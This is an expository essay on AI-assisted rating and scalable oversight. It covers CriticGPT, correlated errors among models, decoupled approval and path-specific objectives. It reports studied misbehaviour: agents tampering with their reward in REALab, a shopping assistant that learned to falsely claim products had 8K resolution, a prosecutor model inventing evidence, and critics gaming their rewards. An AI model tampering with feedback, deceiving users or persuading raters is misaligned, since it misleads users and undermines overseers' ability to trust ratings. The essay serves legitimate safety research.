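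Developers have practical reasons to look at approval. Trębacz and colleagues argue that programmers will ignore a code reviewer they find slow or noisy, so OpenAI accepted one that misses somewhat more problems but raises fewer false alarms. As early signs of success, they report that over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive and that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of comments. Both figures measure acceptance, but they also had people check whether comments were right, and they saw fewer later bug fixes, which is better evidence that the reviewer helped. Programmers eventually find out if their code fails, while a rater who approves an answer to a moral question gets no such feedback.

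### Ratings that return as training data

Ratings can also influence an assistant before developers freeze its weights. Kenton and colleagues call it natural for developers to use a previous generation of model to judge the next one. Developers might choose assistants the same way, and an earlier model has usually been trained on ratings itself. Even if its weights are now fixed, they still reflect what earlier raters rewarded.

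OpenAI reused ratings of ChatGPT's answers to train CriticGPT, a critic it built in 2024 to help people review code. According to *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024), CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, or saved set of weights. The reward model that scored CriticGPT's critiques was trained on comparisons of critiques, plus as many of the ChatGPT ratings as the computing budget allowed, so ratings of ordinary answers affected which critiques scored well. McAleese and colleagues chose the mixture that worked best on their critique data, and did not test whether it made the critiques more persuasive.

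Ratings could also influence an assistant less directly, through published text. If a trainee learns a one-sided style from its raters and users publish its answers, a later assistant, including another developer's, may learn the style from those answers. It is unclear how much of the slant would survive, and a developer can't easily trace it.

### Errors that models share

An assistant that makes the same mistakes as the trainee won't warn the rater about them. This problem doesn't depend on any reward, so separating the assistant's training from the ratings can't solve it.

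In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Their data came from two public leaderboards that together cover several hundred models. On HELM, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, where questions have more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

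Two models from the same company agreed more often, but choosing models from different companies did not remove the problem. On HELM, sharing a company added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while having one model with accuracy a standard deviation above average added more than 5. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the company and the model's architecture mattered more than accuracy. On both, pairs of accurate models shared the most errors, which makes it harder for a developer to find an assistant that is both good and independent.

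Counting agreement alone can mislead, because two accurate models will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjust for this with a measure they call CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach. Suppose two models each answer 60% of four-option questions correctly. Unrelated models would both be right 36% of the time and would choose the same wrong option about 5% of the time, so they would agree on 41% of questions. If the real models agree on 60%, CAPA is about 0.32. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.)

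Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more like itself. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had been more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The preference remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Among 130 models, those with higher accuracy also made more similar errors, even when compared only with models from different developers. These correlations come from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025, so they don't prove that similarity causes the favouritism, and current models may differ.

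An assistant of this kind would be most lenient where its reasoning resembles the trainee's. The trainee wouldn't have to search for the assistant's blind spots, because it would share many of them from the start.

A panel of assistants from different companies may not help much either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a 2026 benchmark, tested models on legal questions, which are also part of the kidney case. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models shared some errors on difficult science questions, and that each tended to repeat its wrong answer when asked again. All four models were wrong on six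 of 46 questions. The sample is small and the analysis exploratory, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between companies' models as confirmation.

Developers can at least look for assistants that make different mistakes. Goel and colleagues tested whether such differences help by having smaller models label training examples for larger ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger model improved more when the two models' errors had been less alike. The effect was weaker but still present after accounting for the difference in their accuracy. A slightly less accurate assistant with unusual errors could therefore be more useful to a rater than the most accurate one available.

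For moral questions, a developer can measure how often two models agree, but not how much of the agreement is error. Calculating CAPA requires each model's accuracy, which can't be measured on the kidney question because it has no answer key. If the trainee and the assistant both give the most weight to years of life gained, they may both be right, or they may have learned the same opinion from similar text. In either case, the rater will see an answer and a briefing that support each other.

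### CriticGPT and planted errors

A developer who does not train the assistant on the ratings has to choose another reward. McAleese and colleagues based CriticGPT's reward on errors they knew about. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as though they had found it in a review. They then compared several critiques of the code, including their own description. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, and trained CriticGPT to score well with it.

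Rewarding help that people like can favour tidiness over completeness. The planted bug limits that problem because the contractor knows at least one thing a good critique should mention. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed with each other less when comparing critiques of unmodified code, and that critics trained only on such comparisons performed much worse. They had worried that contractors couldn't check obscure claims in a critique. A planted bug only partly solves this, since a second, invented problem may still impress the contractor.

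The researchers also made the bugs harder to find as the critic improved. They asked contractors to plant bugs that the current critic missed at least once in three attempts, and they replaced that critic twice while collecting data. This trains the assistant on its blind spots, which would remain if it were frozen. The contractors had to think of the bugs themselves, though, and the trainee may find different blind spots.

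CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each example. Contractors preferred its critiques of naturally occurring bugs to human ones 63% of the time. But it also invented more problems than people did and raised more trivial ones. Critics that made more claims found more real bugs, and the models that invented bugs most often were the most likely to catch real ones.

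To control this trade-off, the researchers had the model write 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more bugs and contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would produce the best ratings. Finding out would have required a separate round of ratings and training for each setting, which they considered too expensive.

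People working with CriticGPT reported fewer nonexistent problems than CriticGPT alone and wrote more complete reviews than people alone. They started from a review that already contained CriticGPT's comments, and they kept or deleted these more often than they added their own. They therefore filtered out some of CriticGPT's false claims.

In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT may have found flaws that people overlooked, or it may have persuaded some contractors to give lower ratings. These answers contained no planted errors, so the figures can't show how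 much each explanation contributed.

The researchers also didn't train a new model on the assisted ratings. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model, and warned that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own into the ratings.

By late 2025, OpenAI was training code reviewers differently. Trębacz and colleagues say that a comment is worth making when

P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

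is above zero. If a real bug costs an hour, checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10, a comment is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. In assisted rating, a false alarm can also lead to a wrong grade, which then affects training, so the assistant should need more confidence before it objects.

They also recommend against using one verifier both to reward a model and to advise people. A verifier used for rewards can be oversensitive, but people need to be able to trust one that advises them. A model trained to satisfy a reward verifier may also write in ways that make human review harder. Their reviewer shares its weights with the code writer but is trained as a separate task, so a developer can separate the rewards without using separate weights.

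### Rewarding an assistant for what happens next

Another option is to judge the assistant by its results, rewarding a critic when its critique leads to a better answer. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Critique-RL* that this can fail even when an answer key determines which answers are better. They train only the critic, which comments on an actor model's solution to a mathematics problem. The actor then revises the solution.

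The critic was first rewarded whenever the actor's revised answer was right, and it became too cautious. It protected right answers from harmful changes but corrected few wrong ones. The actor was right about 66% of the time before any criticism, so a critic could earn most of the available reward by recommending no change. Rewarding the critic for the difference in correctness between the original and revised answers had much the same result.

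They then gave the critic a full point when a wrong answer became right and 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. The critic became too aggressive, correcting more mistakes but also leading the actor to abandon right answers. Each of these rewards made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

Their solution was to train the critic first to judge whether an answer was right, and then to reward it for good revisions while keeping a smaller reward for accurate judgments. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a small Qwen actor got 36.9% right with no critic, 46.1% with a critic that an earlier method had trained only on revisions, and 48.6% with the new critic. The critic's accuracy in telling right answers from wrong ones improved more, from 69.3% to 82.8%.

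The same problem could arise in assisted rating. If a developer rewarded an assistant whenever the rater reached the right verdict, and most of the trainee's answers were good, the assistant could do well by endorsing all of them. A separate reward for recognising bad answers would discourage this. Both rewards require an answer key. Kenton and colleagues also found that critics learned slowly when their reward depended on changing the judge's verdict.

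### Weak critics for stronger models

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) remove the rater from the process. A weaker model comments on a stronger model's answer, and the stronger model revises it. The critic only suggests a direction for revision, such as a missing condition or a case to check, without giving a grade or the correct answer. Neither model gains by persuading a judge, because there is no verdict to win.

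Weak critics seemed to help. On competition mathematics, a critic that solved only 40% of the problems on its own raised a stronger model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%. Another critic raised accuracy on a test of following instructions from 61.6% to 72.1%. On hard science questions, the gain was only 1.5 points.

Some of the improvement probably came from letting the stronger model try again. Jin and colleagues compared its revised answers with its first answers, not with revisions made without a critique. They also tested critiques chosen because they had turned a right answer into a wrong one. When the model had 16 attempts at each instruction task and needed only one success, it succeeded on 77.8% of tasks without critiques, 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 88.0% with these harmful ones. The harmful critiques helped almost as much as the ordinary ones, so the advice can't explain most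 of the gain on these tasks. On the science questions, however, the harmful critiques eliminated the gain.

Jin and colleagues then trained the stronger model to give, without a critique, the answers it had given with one. Its average score on the science questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, but fell to 39.3% by the end of training. Its improvement on the instruction test lasted longer.

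Their training used only critiques that had led to a correct answer and passed a check for relevance and usefulness. For a moral question, the developer could not use the correctness check and would have to judge whether a critique seemed useful. The training would then depend on approval again, this time of the critique.

### Planting errors in a moral briefing

Developers could use CriticGPT's method on parts of a moral question by planting errors and training an assistant to find them. In a briefing on the kidney, they could change the five-year survival figure for older patients from 67.2% to 76.2%, or falsely claim that the transplant ethics committee accepts age as a sole criterion. They could also add a faulty inference, such as concluding that this younger patient will live longer because younger patients do on average. The reward for finding these errors wouldn't depend on what anyone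 thinks the hospital should do.

To plant an error in how much weight the briefing gives to equal treatment, someone must first decide the right weight. Training the assistant on planted errors might even make the rater worse at noticing this kind of slant. If the assistant reliably catches wrong figures and bad inferences, she may trust a briefing that passes its checks, even if the briefing is selective.

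Omissions fall between these cases. A developer could take a briefing that people on both sides accept as complete, delete the age-discrimination statutes and reward the assistant for noticing that they are missing. This training would target the defect in the one-sided briefing, but it would probably bring back CriticGPT's trade-off, because an assistant that lists many supposed omissions is more likely to include the real one. It would also teach the assistant to look only for the kinds of omission that people thought to plant.

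A developer could also reward the whole briefing for a quality other than the grade it produces, such as factual accuracy, fairness to each side or agreement with people's later judgment. The objections to these options below are arguments, not experimental results.

### Factual accuracy

A developer could have checkers compare each claim in a briefing with sources, then reward the assistant for the share that are true. The assistant could then raise its reward by saying less. A full briefing with nine true claims and one mistake scores 90%, while a short one with three true claims that all favour the younger patient scores 100%. Rewarding the number of true claims minus the number of false ones would give the full briefing eight points and the short one three, but it would also reward padding with true claims that don't help the rater decide, such as that kidneys filter blood.

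The developer could instead list the facts that every briefing on a question must include, which would stop both tricks on that question. But deciding which facts belong on the list is part of the moral dispute, since some people think the law is central to the kidney question and others think it hardly matters. An assistant could also still favour one side through the order and emphasis of the facts. Accuracy is still worth rewarding as a minimum, because Wei and colleagues' prosecutor invented evidence when nothing in its reward discouraged it.

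### Stating each side as its holders would

The developer could also reward the assistant for describing each position in a way that people who hold it accept. The developer would recruit people who think the hospital may prefer the younger patient and people who think it may not, and ask each group to score the account of its own view. This doesn't require agreement about who is right. It also discourages one-sided briefings, because people on the other side would mark them down.

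How the developer combines the two sides' scores affects whether the reward favours a balanced briefing over a slanted one. Suppose a slanted briefing gets 9 from one side and 5 from the other, and a balanced one gets 7 from both. Both average 7, so a reward based on the average wouldn't favour either. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, the balanced briefing earns 7 and the slanted one 5.

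This reward still comes from people's approval, so the assistant could learn to flatter each group. People may prefer an inspiring version of their view to an accurate one, and a group that believes something false may mark down a briefing that corrects it. This reward would then encourage the assistant to repeat the mistake, while the reward for accuracy would discourage it. If nobody scores the conclusion, the assistant could also state both positions perfectly and then add a short conclusion that persuades an undecided rater.

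Another weakness is that the result depends on which groups the developer recruits. If the developer recruits only supporters and opponents of using age as a criterion, the assistant's score doesn't fall when it omits the view of people who would use a lottery. Adding more groups reduces this problem, but with many groups the lowest score may come from a small group that no fair description would satisfy. The assistant would then gain most by pleasing that group.

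### Predicting later considered judgment

The most ambitious reward compares the assistant's help with what people conclude after careful thought. The rater could return to the question a month later, hear both sides and grade the answer again. In the simplest version, the assistant predicts the probability p that she will approve, and its reward is

1 − (p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if she approves and 0 if she doesn't. This formula rewards honest predictions as long as the assistant can't affect the outcome. If she has a 70% chance of approving, predicting 70% earns 0.79 on average and predicting 90% earns 0.75.

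But the assistant also writes the briefing. If the briefing makes her 95% likely to approve a month later, the assistant can predict 95% and earn about 0.95. It would earn the same by making her 95% likely to reject, so it no longer gains by promoting the trainee's answer, but it does gain by leaving the rater with a fixed opinion. A month's delay might not weaken the briefing's influence enough, since the conversations about conspiracy theories in Costello, Pennycook and Rand's study still affected people's beliefs after two months.

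A developer could avoid rewarding the assistant for persuading its raters by taking the later judgment from people who never saw the assistant's briefing. The assistant would then have to predict what others would conclude after careful thought, without being able to influence them. It might still learn to predict the group's usual opinions, including its prejudices. Someone also has to decide what counts as careful thought: how long people deliberate, what they read and whom they talk to. A developer who tried several procedures and kept the one whose conclusions it liked would bring its own preferences into the reward.

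Predicting a rater's judgment also differs from helping her reach one. If the assistant shows her its prediction, she may follow it even where it is wrong, as Jain and colleagues' raters did with an AI's verdict. A developer could instead reward briefings that bring her immediate grade closer to the other group's considered grade. But that would reward any means of moving her grade in the right direction, including pressure, even if she had no good reason to change it.

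Considered judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and training needs many thousands of rewards. A developer would probably collect a few hundred judgments and train a reward model to predict the rest. The assistant would then learn to satisfy the reward model and could exploit its mistakes, as happens with reward models trained on ordinary ratings. The inconsistency that Boerstler and colleagues found in people's kidney choices would add to those mistakes.

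A developer could combine the three rewards so that false claims, unfair descriptions and poor predictions all lower the assistant's total reward. It would have to decide how much each should count, and training would push the assistant toward gains where the checks were weakest. It also matters who supplies the rewards. If the developer recruits these people from the same pool as the trainee's raters, the assistant can learn what those raters find convincing without access to any of their grades.

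## Changing how the rating is taken

A developer can keep the assistant and the ratings but change when the rater grades, what she grades, or how the training program turns her grade into reward. The assistant still influences the rater, but gains less by doing so.

### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, consider an agent that can tamper with its own feedback, for instance by pressing a button that adds points to every score it receives. Ordinary training reinforces the pressing, because a high score arrives just after it. Their remedy separates what the agent does from what it gets feedback on:

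1. The agent draws an action at random from its policy and carries it out.
2. It draws a second action from the same policy, independently of the first, and doesn't carry it out. This is the query.
3. A supervisor scores the query. The action from step 1 may distort the score before it reaches the training program.
4. The training program makes the query more or less likely, depending on the score.

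The update rule is

θ ← θ + α · (δ(k) + c) · ∇ log π(k)

Here θ is the agent's weights, α the step size, k the query, π(k) its probability and δ(k) the supervisor's true approval of it. The gradient ∇ log π(k) is the direction to move the weights to make k more likely. The distortion c depends on the action the agent carried out. The agent drew that action independently of the query, so c is the same on average for every query. Since the query probabilities must add up to one, the effects of c on the different queries cancel out on average, and only the true approval affects the training.

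Suppose the agent works half the time and presses the button half the time. The supervisor scores working at 1 and pressing at 0, and each press adds 5 to the score the agent receives. Under ordinary training, working earns 1 and pressing earns 5. With decoupled approval, a query about either action has an even chance of coinciding with a press, so working averages 3.5 and pressing averages 2.5. Both averages are too high by 2.5, so working keeps its correct one-point lead.

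The proof assumes that the distortion adds the same amount to every query and that the supervisor can accurately score actions she never sees carried out, including their long-term consequences.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, and the agent can push the blocks.

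| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, minus a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain from it, and decoupled approval brought tampering down to that level. Most of the improvement came from using approval at all. The agent maximised approval one action at a time, so it gained nothing by preparing to tamper later. Assisted rating takes only one step, so that doesn't help there. Only the smaller drop, from 18% to 6%, came from decoupling (26% to 12% with a different learning algorithm). The supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards,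 so the experiment doesn't show how well people score actions that never happen.

### When the rater has to read what she rates

A rater has to read a briefing to score it, and reading it is how the briefing influences her, whereas a supervisor can score "press the button" without anyone pressing it. In the update rule, c then depends on k, and nothing cancels. If the rater gives the one-sided kidney briefing eight and the full one six, she will do so whichever message the model sent her before. Uesato and colleagues recognise that "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score specifically for queries about themselves, violate their assumption. They suspect that the method could still work if such actions are rare enough at each step, but in assisted rating they are not rare, since every briefing affects its own grade to some extent.

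Decoupling can still help when something other than the item being rated influences the rater. For example, suppose an assistant chats with the rater before she grades, and its flattery adds a point to every grade she gives afterwards. If she then grades an independently drawn message, flattering and plain messages get the same extra point, so the assistant gains nothing from having flattered her in the chat.

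A developer could also separate the briefing from the answer being graded. The model writes an answer and a briefing to support it, then independently writes a second answer. The rater reads the briefing but grades the second answer, and the developer uses that grade to train only the model's answers, not its briefings. A briefing that puts the rater in a generous mood then raises the grade for "yes" and "no" equally.

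A one-sided briefing doesn't help the two answers equally. Suppose a briefing adds two points to the answer it supports and nothing to the other, and the model argues for "yes" 70% of the time. Then "yes" answers gain 1.4 points on average and "no" answers gain 0.6. Training would strengthen whichever answer the model already argues for more often. The developer could fix this by drawing briefings for the two sides equally often, so that each answer gains one point on average. But if "yes" is easier to argue for, it would keep an advantage it may not deserve.

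Decoupled approval fits best where the assistant does something other than write to the rater. Uesato and colleagues compare it to a supervisor who reads a short description of each action and scores it before the agent acts. An assistant could submit its searches this way. The rater would see "age-discrimination law and transplants" and say whether it is worth looking up, before she or the assistant knows what the search will find. The reward for searching then could not depend on how convincing the results were. This would make it harder for an assistant to avoid bad news by never looking for it, though the rater would still have to notice that a search is missing from the list.

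### Leaving the changed rater out of the reward

Another approach allows the rater's views to change but doesn't reward the model for the change. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. One of its examples is a person's political beliefs, and moral views also fit the definition well. Beliefs can be hard to write a reward for because there is no accepted ranking of them, or because it would be wrong to build one into a machine.

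Their method calculates what an action would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. Write U for the total reward, a for the action and Z₀ for the delicate part under the default. The model then maximises

U(a, Z₀)

instead of U(a, Z), where Z is the delicate part as the action really leaves it.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as though the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, this agent takes the short path, because it responds to changes without having a reason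 to cause them. The underlying test in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) is whether it would matter to the agent if it could choose its influence on one thing separately from its other effects.

Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a system whose article recommendations change its users' tastes. The path-specific objective slowed but didn't stop the drift in tastes, and it didn't noticeably reduce accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. The method therefore protects people only if unintended influence is mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and admit that it is hard to prove.

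Decoupled approval is a special case of this method in which the feedback process is the delicate part. For assisted rating, the developer has to decide which parts of the rater's mental state count as delicate. If all her beliefs about the answer are delicate, the rating provides no training signal, because both the answer and the briefing affect the rating only through those beliefs. The developer would have to treat only some of the rater's mental state as delicate, perhaps her values but not her factual beliefs.

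Suppose her grade for "yes" is a weighted average of two scores, one for years of life gained and one for equal treatment. Before the briefing, she scores them 5 and 3, with weights of 40% and 60%, so her grade is 3.8. The briefing convinces her that the transplant would gain more years, which raises the first score to 8. It also leads her to care more about years of life, so her weights become 70% and 30%. Her grade is now 6.5. With the new score and her old weights it would have been 5.0, so the path-specific reward includes only 1.2 of the 2.7 points gained.

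This division gets some cases wrong in both directions. A briefing that quotes only the survival figures influences her through her factual beliefs, so it keeps its full reward despite being selective. But if the assistant honestly points out that she would object to the same reasoning applied to sex or race, and she changes her weights after thinking about it, the objective treats the change as tampering and the argument loses its reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is itself a complicated ethical decision.

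The division is even harder to measure. No experiment can isolate an effect of this kind if one variable affects the outcome both by a path that counts and by a path that doesn't. In the kidney case, facts affect the rater's grade by both paths. Learning about the age-discrimination statutes may lower her grade for "yes" directly, and may also lead her to care more about equal treatment, which would lower it further. A developer would need to assume how much of the drop came by each path, or simulate a rater in enough detail to calculate it.

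### Grades before and after the help

A developer can at least measure the briefing's influence by asking the rater for more than one grade. The rater could write down her own view of the question, grade the trainee's answer, then read the briefing and grade the answer again. Her written view records where she started, and the change between the two grades shows the briefing's effect on her grading.

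The developer can train on either grade or on a combination. The earlier grade avoids the briefing's influence but also loses its help. A compromise is to limit how much the briefing can add. Suppose the rater gives the kidney answer five before any briefing, and would give it eight after the one-sided briefing or six after the full one. If the briefing can add at most one point, the answer gets six either way, and the one-sided style has no advantage. The drawback is that when a rater has badly misunderstood the medicine and rightly moves from three to eight, that change also counts for only one point.

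Recording a first opinion does not seem to protect people from being influenced afterwards. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, each with two possible answers. Participants stated how likely they thought each answer was before seeing GPT-4's answer, again after seeing it, and a third time after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right.

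Reading GPT-4's answer moved participants towards it, and their own research moved them further, even when the answer was wrong. They moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as confirmation. In the end they got about 74% of the questions right, and they would have got 75% by accepting every GPT-4 answer. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to research, but these gave no overall benefit. For the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

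Every participant gave a first estimate, so the experiment can't show whether giving one reduced the influence. It does show that the extra measurements are useful, because a developer who saw only the final confidence would have attributed it all to 20 minutes of checking, when part of it came from reading the AI's answer.

Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers became clearly more accurate only when the assistant was limited to sources and quotations. Recchia and colleagues' participants could consult any source they liked, but only after they had seen the AI's conclusion. If the conclusion shapes what people look for, raters should read the sources before the trainee's answer. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this, but a developer could easily test it by changing the order. Even if raters read the sources first, a trainee could still choose them selectively.

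### Grades after the consequences

A rater often grades an answer by guessing how well following it will turn out, and the answer itself can make her guess too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing her the outcome before she grades. Since real outcomes take time and can hurt people, a model simulates them. The simulator isn't given what the assistant said, so the assistant can't directly make the predicted outcome look better. It can affect the outcome only through what the user decides to do, and misleading advice lowers its grade by leading to worse decisions. Even an inaccurate simulator removes the incentive to mislead, provided that the assistant can't influence the simulator's mistakes.

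The researchers trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. A larger Llama model played a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant which of three products had it. The larger model also simulated the outcome and supplied the ratings. The researchers scored each purchase at −1 if the product lacked the feature, and otherwise by how close its price was to that of the cheapest product with the feature, with 1 as the best score. Buying nothing scored 0.

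When the customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's purchases got worse. The assistant learned to claim that televisions without 8K resolution had it. When the customer gave the rating after finding out whether the product met the requirement, satisfaction and purchases both improved.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two kinds of assistant.

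| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted buying | 64% | 23% |

The first row matters most to a developer who relies on ordinary ratings. People liked the two assistants equally at the point when raters usually grade, although most buyers who used one of them wanted to return the product.

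This is strong evidence that the timing of a rating changes what a model learns, but the outcome in a shop is unusually clear, because the television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. The consequences of a kidney allocation are only partly clear. A simulation could show the rater that the younger patient's transplant is still working after five years and that the older patient died waiting, and show her the reverse case for comparison. This would correct a trainee that exaggerated the medical benefit, but it would not show her whether the hospital treated the older patient fairly. A simulator that described one death in more detail than the other would also be persuading her.

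Outcomes are more useful for rating moral advice that someone acts on. If a chatbot encouraged a woman to break with her brother, she can say a year later whether she regrets it. But as with the rated Claude conversations, she can regret an influence only if she no longer agrees with it. If the advice changed her values, she will rate it by her new ones.

### Panels and shared errors

Asking more raters reduces random mistakes. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n raters is as reliable as that of

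n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. Nine raters whose errors have a correlation of 0.44 count as about two, and no number of such raters counts as more than 2.3.

This problem is pronounced in panels of AI judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the judges' errors were so similar that the best single judge beat the panel. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of several judges did not reliably beat the most accurate judge on any of seven sets of material. An earlier experiment found that human groups did gain from voting after a debate, so these results may overstate the problem for people. But they apply directly to a developer who replaces some of the raters with models.

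UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the use of fallible raters, possibly with AI advisers, as a problem of mechanism design. This branch of economics designs rules under which self-interested players produce a good result. The institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a rule for errors that more votes can't remove. It assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which. In a debate, one AI defends a claim and the other attacks it, and the human judges settle the smaller questions on which the claim depends. The attacker may overturn any of the human answers, up to a fraction ε of all questions. The defender wins only if its argument still holds under every set of errors of that size.

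Suppose the case for "yes, the hospital may prefer the younger patient" depends on 40 smaller judgments, all equally common, and ε is 5%, so the attacker can overturn two of them. If the whole case depends on the judgment that years of life matter more than equal treatment, the attacker overturns that one and wins. The defender needs at least three separate lines of argument, each sufficient on its own.

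The post itself points out a serious difficulty, that ε depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on only 2% of the questions they ordinarily face, but trained debaters choose what to ask. If they learn to draw half of their questions from that 2%, the judges will be wrong half the time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same problem in AI-written research, because training concentrates a model's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

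A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε when there are no correct answers to compare with. One reply was that larger teams with more expertise and time could estimate it. Another was to raise ε until the system stops making progress and then lower it slightly, though the person who suggested this admitted that it has little to do with safety. On a moral question, a larger team could show how often quick verdicts change after longer thought, but not whether the new verdicts are correct.

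### Fresh ratings as an alarm

Any of these measures can fail without the developer noticing, because the ratings keep rising either way. A developer can set aside a small number of more careful ratings and compare the ordinary ones with them to see when the ordinary ones are no longer informative.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI safety experiments. A weak model graded the trainee's work and supplied the reward. Every 50 training steps, an expert graded 100 fresh samples. If the expert's average had fallen by a standard deviation or more, the researchers stopped training, collected new written feedback from the expert, used it to improve the weak grader, and started again.

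When they trained directly on the expert's scores, the scores rose by 39 points on a 100-point scale for the stories and 18 for the plans. They then measured how much of that gain each alternative method achieved and how many fewer expert ratings it needed.

| How the weak grader learned from the expert | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8% of the gain | 39% |
| Through improved instructions | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert ratings | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
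| Through further training | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; all of it, with 3 times fewer | All of it, with 10 times fewer |

The alarm was necessary because, with an unimproved grader, the expert's scores rose at first and then fell within a few hundred steps, at a point that varied from run to run. Ye and Benton checked often because they also found the damage difficult to reverse. In the experiments that only improved the grader's instructions, they used most of their expert ratings for these checks and for choosing between graders. The experiments with further training used no alarm and refreshed the grader on a fixed schedule.

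Written feedback helped more than scores. A grader that learned only from the expert's scores became unreliable within 200 steps every time, even after an update. This may matter for moral ratings, where a rater's reasons show whether they objected to the conclusion or to something missing from the briefing.

Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert on the stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on the plans. Unlike a person, these models don't tire, and they come from the same developer as Haiku, one of the models being trained. Ye and Benton describe the substitution as a simplification, and they ran each method only once or twice. The experiment shows that a better judge can detect when a weaker one has stopped being useful, but not that a human expert would notice when a persuasive model has won over ordinary raters, since the same arguments might persuade the expert.

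### An independent check for moral answers

Ye and Benton list moral philosophy among the fields their method is for, and they treat the expert's score as correct by definition. Nobody has that authority over the kidney question, so a check on moral ratings has to come from independent people, who have not read the assistant's briefings and whose verdicts are never used as reward.

A developer could recruit such a panel from people who disagree about the use of age, give them a file of medical and legal facts that both sides accept, and let them take their time. The panel would grade the trainee's current answers, and the developer would compare its grades with those from assisted raters. Considered judgments are scarce, but Ye and Benton used only 100 ratings for each check.

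Suppose during training the average assisted grade rises from 6 to 8.5, while the panel's average rises from 6 to 6.5. The answers have improved by half a point by the panel's standards, and the other two points come from something only the assisted raters saw. This could be persuasion or a good explanation missing from the panel's file. To find out, the developer could give some of the panel the briefing's factual claims without its arguments. If their grades don't change, the facts do not explain the difference.

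The panel would still read the trainee's answers, which can be persuasive without any briefing. An editor could first reduce each answer to its conclusion and reasons in plain words, but this would also hide real differences in clarity.

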